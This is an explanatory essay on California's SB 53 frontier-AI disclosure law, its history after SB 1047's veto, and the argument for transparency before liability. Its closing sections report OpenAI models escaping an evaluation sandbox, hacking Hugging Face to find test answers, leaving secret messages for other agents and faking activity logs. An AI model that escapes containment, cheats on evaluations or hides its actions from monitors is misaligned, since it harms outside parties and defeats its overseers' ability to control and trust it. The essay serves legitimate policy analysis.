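# Transparency now, liability later: the case for disclosure first behind California's SB 53

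## What did California reject in 2024 and adopt in 2025?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires companies building the most powerful AI systems to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Newsom had vetoed a much more demanding bill by Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024, and much of the argument over SB 53 is about the differences between the two bills.

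Both bills deal with frontier models, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training by the developer. Computing power is a proxy for capability, since developers have improved their models largely by using more of it.

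A state can regulate such models through disclosure rules, liability, or licensing. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or report what it knows and does, and it risks a fine if it fails to do so or lies. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, so a developer could comply with every disclosure rule and still owe its victims money. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. SB 53 is a disclosure law. Many of its backers defended that choice with a sequencing argument, which holds that a state should start with disclosure and add heavier rules once disclosure has produced evidence.

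### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered models that passed the same 10^26 mark and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, developers would have needed a full set of safety protocols before training began, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts at safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards and updated the law's scope by regulation. Operators of large computing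 clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

SB 1047 would have let a developer assess its own model and release it without a licence or other approval. But if the model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. This comes close to liability, although the Attorney General would have brought the case, not the people the model had harmed.

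In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it disregarded where a system was used, applying strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them, with no special provision for systems that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, he argued that the bill lacked an empirical basis, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

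In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable. But he first wanted an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent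 evaluation of developers' safety claims. SB 53 adopted the first three of these recommendations.

### What SB 53 requires

The act has two tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or sets out to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. Most of the act's obligations fall on large frontier developers.

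A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

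The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, what the company does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models that it runs only in-house. The act doesn't set a standard for any of these topics. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it need not hire any particular evaluator or give one a set amount of access. It must follow the framework it has written, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. Somewhat perversely, a company that makes strict, specific promises therefore has more ways to break the law than one that makes vague promises.

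A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

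Frontier developers of either size must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents cover certain harms and certain kinds of deception by a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. Large developers send OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The act exempts both the incident reports and these summaries from California's public records law, so the public does not see them. From 2027, OES must produce a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed.

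Finally, a frontier developer may not silence or punish employees who warn the authorities, or the right people inside the company, of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or of a breach of the act. Once an employee shows that the warning contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

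### Fines, and who pays for harm

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement the act prohibits, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The civil penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model but has less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

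SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's would have been. The top fine is fixed at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's revenue, because that category starts at $500 million. SB 1047's maximum penalty would have grown with the size of the training run, at 10% of the cost of compute for a first offence and 30% for a repeat. A developer that had spent $100 million on compute would have faced up to $10 million and then $30 million, and ten times as much if it had spent $1 billion.

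The comparison has limits. SB 53's cap applies to each violation, so fines for several failures could add up. The two penalties also punish different things. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its framework, making false statements or failing to file required documents, whether or not anyone was hurt. A company that contributed to a disaster owes nothing under SB 53 if it did none of these.

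SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. If a frontier model helped someone poison a town, the act by itself would give the victims no claim against the developer. Only employees who suffer retaliation gain a new right to sue. Victims would have to turn to ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue those who hurt them through negligence or a defective product. Section 5 of the act preserves existing rights and remedies, and makes the act's duties cumulative with duties under other law. The California Legislature used the language of negligence in its findings, where it wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But a finding imposes no duty, and courts still have to work out how negligence or product law would apply to a frontier model.

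### How the bill grew and then shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 8 April, describes a bill with two parts, both kept from SB 1047. One protected whistleblowers, and the other planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The bill was not yet a disclosure law and required neither frameworks nor incident reports. The committee received no opposition in time for the hearing, and the Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. Later committee papers still listed that vote at the top, although the bill had changed substantially since then.

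The Working Group's report came out three weeks after the Senate vote, and on 8 July Wiener amended the bill to add safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener describing the change as a "broader effort to boost transparency" that would also advance an industrial policy for AI.

The bill was at its strongest in mid-July. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), sets out amendments from the 16 July hearing that added yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow. The committee also wanted developers to disclose whether they could still shut a model down in an emergency. SB 1047 would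 have gone further and required them to keep that ability. The signed act contains neither the audits nor the disclosure requirement.

The cuts came in two rounds of amendments, on 2 and 5 September. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) indicate that the first round removed the audits, before the larger rewrite in the second. The bill was much narrower when the committee took it up again on 11 September.

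| | July 2025 text, with committee amendments | Act as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Power to update who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature only, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties |
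| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for incident risk |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last row is the exception, since a lower casualty threshold brings more risks under the act. The amendments also barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and excluded losses in share value from the damage that counts towards the $1 billion threshold.

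Of these changes, removing the audits altered the nature of the law most. An outside auditor would have checked each year whether a company did what its published document promised. The Attorney General must now learn of a breach from an employee, the company's own filings or the news. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the deleted clause had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Removing the Attorney General's rule-making power will take longer to have an effect. The 10^26 threshold is now fixed in statute, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the Legislature will have to pass another bill to cover them.

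### Who wanted it, who did not, and the votes

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a coalition letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they described it as faithful to the Working Group's recommendations and stressed that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. The letter evidently predates the September rewrite, since in it they still praise the Attorney General's power to update the law's scope. The sponsors also emphasised different parts of the bill. When the Assembly passed it, Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) led with CalCompute and the promise of public computing power.

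Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the only frontier developer the committee listed as a supporter. It told the committee that it preferred federal rules, but that powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and pointed out that the bill would legally require what it and several competitors were already doing. OpenAI, one of the competitors it named, is not listed as a supporter or an opponent.

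Two trade associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, said they would oppose it unless the Legislature amended it further, and sent a joint letter detailing their objections to the 5 September text.

Their first objection was that the bill sorted developers by size instead of by the risk of their models. They argued that small companies can build powerful models too, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Working Group's report had already cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, using the same example. Newsom's veto message had made a related complaint about SB 1047's focus on the largest models, and SB 53 added a second size test to the first in response. The letter overstated the point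 when it described the bill as reaching frontier models only if their developer had $500 million in revenue, because smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

The rest of the letter objected to the burdens on developers. The associations worried about trade secrets and security, called the quarterly summaries to OES unnecessary, and wanted confidential information exempted so that developers would not have to justify each redaction. They asked for clearer limits on a developer's responsibility once outsiders have modified its model, and they considered the special whistleblower rules redundant. They thought a $1 million fine was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and the 15-day reporting deadline too rigid when an investigation might still be under way. They also wanted a right to cure, which would give developers at least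 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

The committee printed the letter without a rebuttal, but the bill already addressed some of its objections. OES must restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them. A developer can amend an incident report as it learns more. The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the amount must depend on the severity of the violation, so a clerical error should cost far less. On company size, the Legislature concedes in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The associations did not get a right to cure, as the text of 5 September passed without further amendment.

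The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives the result as 45 to 7, but its analysis was printed before the roll call was available. The bill then returned to the Senate, which approved the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). No senator had voted against the bill in May, when it dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute.

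Newsom signed SB 53 sixteen days later. In the California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said that the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. The office offered the law as a model for the nation in the absence of a federal one. In a joint statement included in the announcement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote that the act "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. The clause that would have had outside auditors do the verifying had been removed from the bill four weeks before the signing.

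## Why did supporters want disclosure before liability or licensing?

The case for starting with disclosure rests on how little lawmakers know about frontier models. It has five premises:

1. Evidence of catastrophic risk from frontier models is thin but growing.
2. Developers hold most of that evidence.
3. Fixed technical rules go out of date quickly.
4. Mandatory disclosure costs little, exposes risks, and stops developers from cutting safety work to keep up with rivals.
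5. Once lawmakers have this information, they can write better rules.

The argument for disclosure first has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that a state should start with disclosure because there is little evidence so far, with no commitment about what comes afterwards. The stronger version is that liability or licensing should then follow. The premises support the weaker version better, because better rules need not be stricter. Disclosure could show that the risks are small or that developers already manage them well, so anyone who expects liability or licensing to follow is also predicting what the evidence will show.

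### The Working Group's reasoning

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, gives the fullest defence of these premises. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term taken from an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in AI capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read Newsom's veto as a response to the same dilemma. Disclosure looks like a way out because a state can require it immediately and doing so produces evidence.

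By mid-2025 the evidence for some harms from AI was solid. Bommasani and colleagues list scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations. They call the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control unclear but growing. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, and others thought large-scale harm could come within months. Much of the evidence for these dangers was recent. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

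Both warnings came from the developers' own publications, and the public had no right to either. On a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that developers know the most about what their models can do, but doubt that developers understand the risks well enough by themselves. They therefore want outside evaluators as well as disclosure.

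Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry to show what can happen when companies keep what they know about their products' harms to themselves. Independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release their internal evidence, and in 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion or more over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, but they argue that a state should not have to wait decades for a court to make a company disclose what it already knows.

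Encode AI (2025) and 22 other organisations drew a similar lesson from social media in a letter to Newsom of 24 September 2025. They argued that policymakers had failed to foresee the harms of social media and that basic transparency rules would have helped. They also wrote that, with legal protection, whistleblowers such as the former Facebook employees Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar could have come forward years earlier. The comparison makes a good case for protecting whistleblowers, but it fits SB 53 badly because the act deals only with catastrophes from single incidents. Gradual harm to children's mental health would fall outside it.

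Anthropic made the strongest case that technical rules go out of date. In a letter of 23 July 2024 on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) described its experience with its own safety framework, the first in the industry. Its leaders had spent months drafting it but found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic feared that a state agency would do no better and would lock the industry into poor practices. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers had begun to improve models by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which makes a threshold based on the computing power used in training less reliable.

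Not all of the supporters' historical examples favour waiting. The internet's designers made early security choices that were very hard to reverse later. California's building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair, and builders still put up houses every day. Both examples support technical rules that officials can update, rather than having none at first.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the information for internal use, which limits the extra work of disclosing it. Incident reporting takes even less work because a developer has to report only when something goes wrong. It can also alert regulators to harms that nobody thought to list in advance, and help developers fix a shared flaw before it causes an accident. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports don't bury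 serious ones, and reviewing it regularly to decide whether to widen it.

Some of the supporters' own evidence complicates the case for disclosure first. By one estimate, the federal system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. They also cite low compliance with mandatory reporting in medicine. If a reporting system is cheap because nobody checks the reports, it may produce little evidence.

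When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, it argued that without the law, developers would face growing competitive pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes (Anthropic, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues hope that companies will compete to be safer, but only if outsiders verify what the companies publish.

They don't recommend liability or licensing as the next step, but they argue that a government that knows what developers do about safety can judge whether it needs to intervene further. Incident reports can also show where existing agencies lack the authority to act.

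### Who wanted liability, and when

In 2024 Anthropic wanted liability at the same time as disclosure, rather than later. Its July letter proposed requiring developers to publish safety plans but letting them decide what to put in them. Before any harm occurred, the state would have acted mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, or lied about it. If a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would have shared liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

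Anthropic called this last part the core of its proposal. It reasoned that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. The proposal would delay only detailed technical requirements until the industry knew what worked.

A month later, on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the company thought the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He suggested harder incentives, such as stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. He thought prescriptive rules like those for aircraft might make sense in two or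 three years.

The law that Anthropic endorsed a year later came close to what Amodei had warned about, although it lets the state fine a company that breaks its own framework. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for a better test of which models the law covers, more detail from developers about their tests and safeguards, and power for regulators to update the rules. The endorsement mentioned neither liability nor licensing. The most likely explanation is political, since Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

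In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei criticized the plan in a New York Times essay because AI was advancing too fast for such a long ban. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted lawmakers to write transparency rules for AI companies instead.

Amodei was more explicit about the next step in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He hoped that transparency laws would provide evidence of how likely and how severe the danger of AI systems acting on their own was. Later laws could then target the risks for which there was evidence, and strong evidence would justify strong rules. This goes further than the weaker version, but it is conditional on that evidence, and he did not say that the strong rules should take the form of liability or licensing.

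The bill's sponsors did not promise liability in their August or September letters. In a press release of 9 July 2025, Encode AI (2025) quoted the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who each called the bill a step towards addressing the risks but did not say what the next step should be. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said that the bill would give the public "visibility" into how developers kept their systems secure. In a letter of 7 August, Encode AI (2025), the Secure AI Project and their allies told an Assembly committee that the bill would help gather evidence about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, at little cost to developers. The version they were backing still included independent audits from 2030, so they did support disclosure first and verification later.

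Wiener did not either. In his statement for the July hearing, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, he cited growing evidence of severe risks and presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the Working Group's recommendations. The only later change he mentioned was that the Attorney General could adjust which companies the law covered. Wiener had already tried to pass penalties for harm in SB 1047, so he may have settled for disclosure because that bill was vetoed, not because he thought disclosure should come first.

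None of these supporters used the slogan "transparency now, liability later" in these statements. It would overstate what most of them promised, and it misstates the 2024 position of Anthropic, which wanted transparency and liability at the same time.

### Is thin evidence a reason to wait?

Critics of evidence-based AI policy worry that waiting for evidence can delay action until a disaster happens. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth launch after nine safe flights had made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

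But Casper and colleagues end up defending disclosure. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as risk assessments and incident reports, sooner because they reduce that uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that evidence must consist of actual harm, writing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do.

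This argument is an answer to people who would wait for the evidence before acting, but it doesn't show how long lawmakers can rely on disclosure alone. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei estimated that serious misuse of AI could begin within one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might become sensible in two to three. On those estimates, the danger could arrive before the rules did. He could accept that gap because he wanted liability, or some other hard incentive, to cover it, but SB 53 leaves it largely uncovered.

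Liability also requires less advance knowledge than the alternatives. A regulator who writes a technical rule has to know which precautions work, and an official who grants licences needs a standard for refusing one. Under liability, the developer chooses its own precautions, and a court decides after an accident whether they were reasonable. Anthropic made this point in July 2024, adding that people who doubt the risk could decline to prepare for it, at their own peril. Lawsuits can also bring out evidence because each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which is how the public learned what the tobacco companies knew.

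There are good reasons not to rely on liability first. The tobacco cases came after decades of deaths, and Bommasani and colleagues call litigation "reactive and piecemeal". A developer may also be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. Courts also need some idea of what counts as reasonable care, which is hard to establish in a young industry.

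Liability can discourage companies from recording risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They propose requiring developers to keep such documents and letting courts compare them with those of rival developers. Disclosure rules would then create the records, and liability would give companies a reason to act on them. Thin evidence is therefore a good reason to delay detailed technical mandates and licensing, but a much weaker reason to delay liability.

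SB 53 may achieve a little of this combination by accident, because a victim who sues under ordinary negligence law could cite a developer's published framework, or a competitor's stricter one, as evidence of what reasonable care required.

### Would disclosure lead to better rules?

Companies have some control over what they disclose. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. A legal duty to disclose is meant to prevent such omissions, and SB 53 backs its duty with whistleblower protection and fines for false statements. But the act lets developers decide how to assess their own risks, so a company can accurately report the results of a test that was too easy.

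Bommasani and colleagues discuss a related criticism, "transparency washing", in which disclosure substitutes for real change. They answer that journalists, researchers and officials can hold companies to account if the information is public, and that independent checks should back up the disclosures. This is a better defence of their own recommendations than of SB 53, which keeps incident reports confidential and doesn't require audits.

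A disclosure law can also fail to lead to stronger rules. After the 1966 cigarette warning, weak federal rules overrode tougher state efforts. The ten-year freeze that Amodei opposed in 2025 would have had a similar effect on AI, and Encode organised five open letters against it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the opportunity to legislate may not last, and recommend a concrete plan for using the disclosed information in later decisions. SB 53 contains only part of such a plan. State agencies must publish yearly summaries of incidents and advise on whom the law should cover, but the Legislature does not have to respond.

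OpenAI had the opposite fear, that a modest law would grow into a heavy one. It drew a comparison with the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Critics blame that law for long delays in building homes. The comparison is partly fair, because environmental review is also largely a duty to investigate and publish. But much of the delay comes from private lawsuits and the need to finish the review before building starts. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a breach of the disclosure rules, and a developer does not need anyone's approval to release a model.

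Casper and colleagues concede that regulation tends to expand. They reply that disclosure would lead to heavier rules only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers to pass them, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Supporters of the stronger version see heavier rules as the purpose of disclosure.

One might also be suspicious of a law that, as Anthropic acknowledged, formalises what many large developers already do. Casper and colleagues raise a similar concern about researchers. They found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One was Fei-Fei Li, who also co-led the Working Group. Another of the group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. These connections are a reason to examine the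 argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

SB 53's main duties apply only to large companies, so it does not protect them from small competitors in the usual way. It also stops companies from abandoning voluntary commitments when these become expensive. In August 2024, Anthropic noted that some developers had made no such commitments or only vague ones. But if the leading developers were already publishing most of what the law requires, lawmakers would not learn much from making it compulsory. Most of the new information would have to come from the confidential incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use.

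## Has disclosure produced the evidence it was meant to produce?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It creates five streams of information, and the public can read only two of them.

| Information | Who can read it | What the annual reports must add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI frameworks | Anyone | Nothing |
| Transparency reports on new models | Anyone | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident reports | OES, and officials it passes them to | Anonymous, aggregated information from OES |
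| Summaries of risks from internal use | OES staff who need to see them | Nothing |
| Whistleblower reports to the state | The Attorney General, and officials the office passes them to | Anonymous, aggregated information from the Attorney General |

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, whether the office's online portal had received any reports. Snow answered that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on that summer's incidents but gave no number, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has no figures either. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

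The first official figures should come in the annual reports due from OES and the Attorney General on 1 January 2027. Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Because there are so few frontier developers, the reports may offer little beyond a count. They need not include an event that OES does not regard as a critical safety incident.

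The summaries of internal use will remain the least visible. The act requires no annual report on them and does not expressly let OES pass them to the Legislature. A developer must summarise "any assessment" it makes, so if it makes none, it has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that reporting rules of this kind can reward a company for assessing its risks less often or less rigorously. SB 53 limits this problem somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks on assessing internal use.

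The published documents have produced more evidence, though much of it concerns what companies plan to do. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls this "disclosure of intentions", as opposed to verified compliance. It came out ten days after the act took effect, so it assesses the act's text rather than its results. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its commitments in this way if it publishes the new framework and its reasons.

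### A promise in OpenAI's own words

An early dispute over the act came from comparing two public documents. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

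Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

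The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

To win a case like this, the Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that OpenAI's sentence meant what the Midas Project thought it meant. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, he would have to show that the model had an ability that OpenAI says nobody can yet measure definitively. The act gives him some help. It requires courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, and it allows good faith as an excuse for a misleading statement but not for failing to follow a framework. But it does not specify how a judge should read an ambiguous framework.

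OpenAI could avoid a similar complaint by rewriting the passage to match its own interpretation. The complaint would then have made the framework clearer but the model no safer. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Still, the act gave outsiders commitments to hold OpenAI to, since breaking one can now lead to a fine.

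### The breach of Hugging Face

A much harder case for the incident-reporting duty arose in July. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. They carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and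 the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own test. At the hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI said the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

Snow told lawmakers that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

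1. **Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.** No public account of the breach describes an injury.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** The breach resembled two of the listed dangers, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. But it came nowhere near the act's thresholds for casualties or damage.
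3. **Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.** Even if OpenAI lost control of its models, financial damage alone does not count.
4. **Deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.** The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth could plausibly apply. In their July analysis, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI, since nobody had said publicly whether the models tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that helps answer this. They found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200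 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

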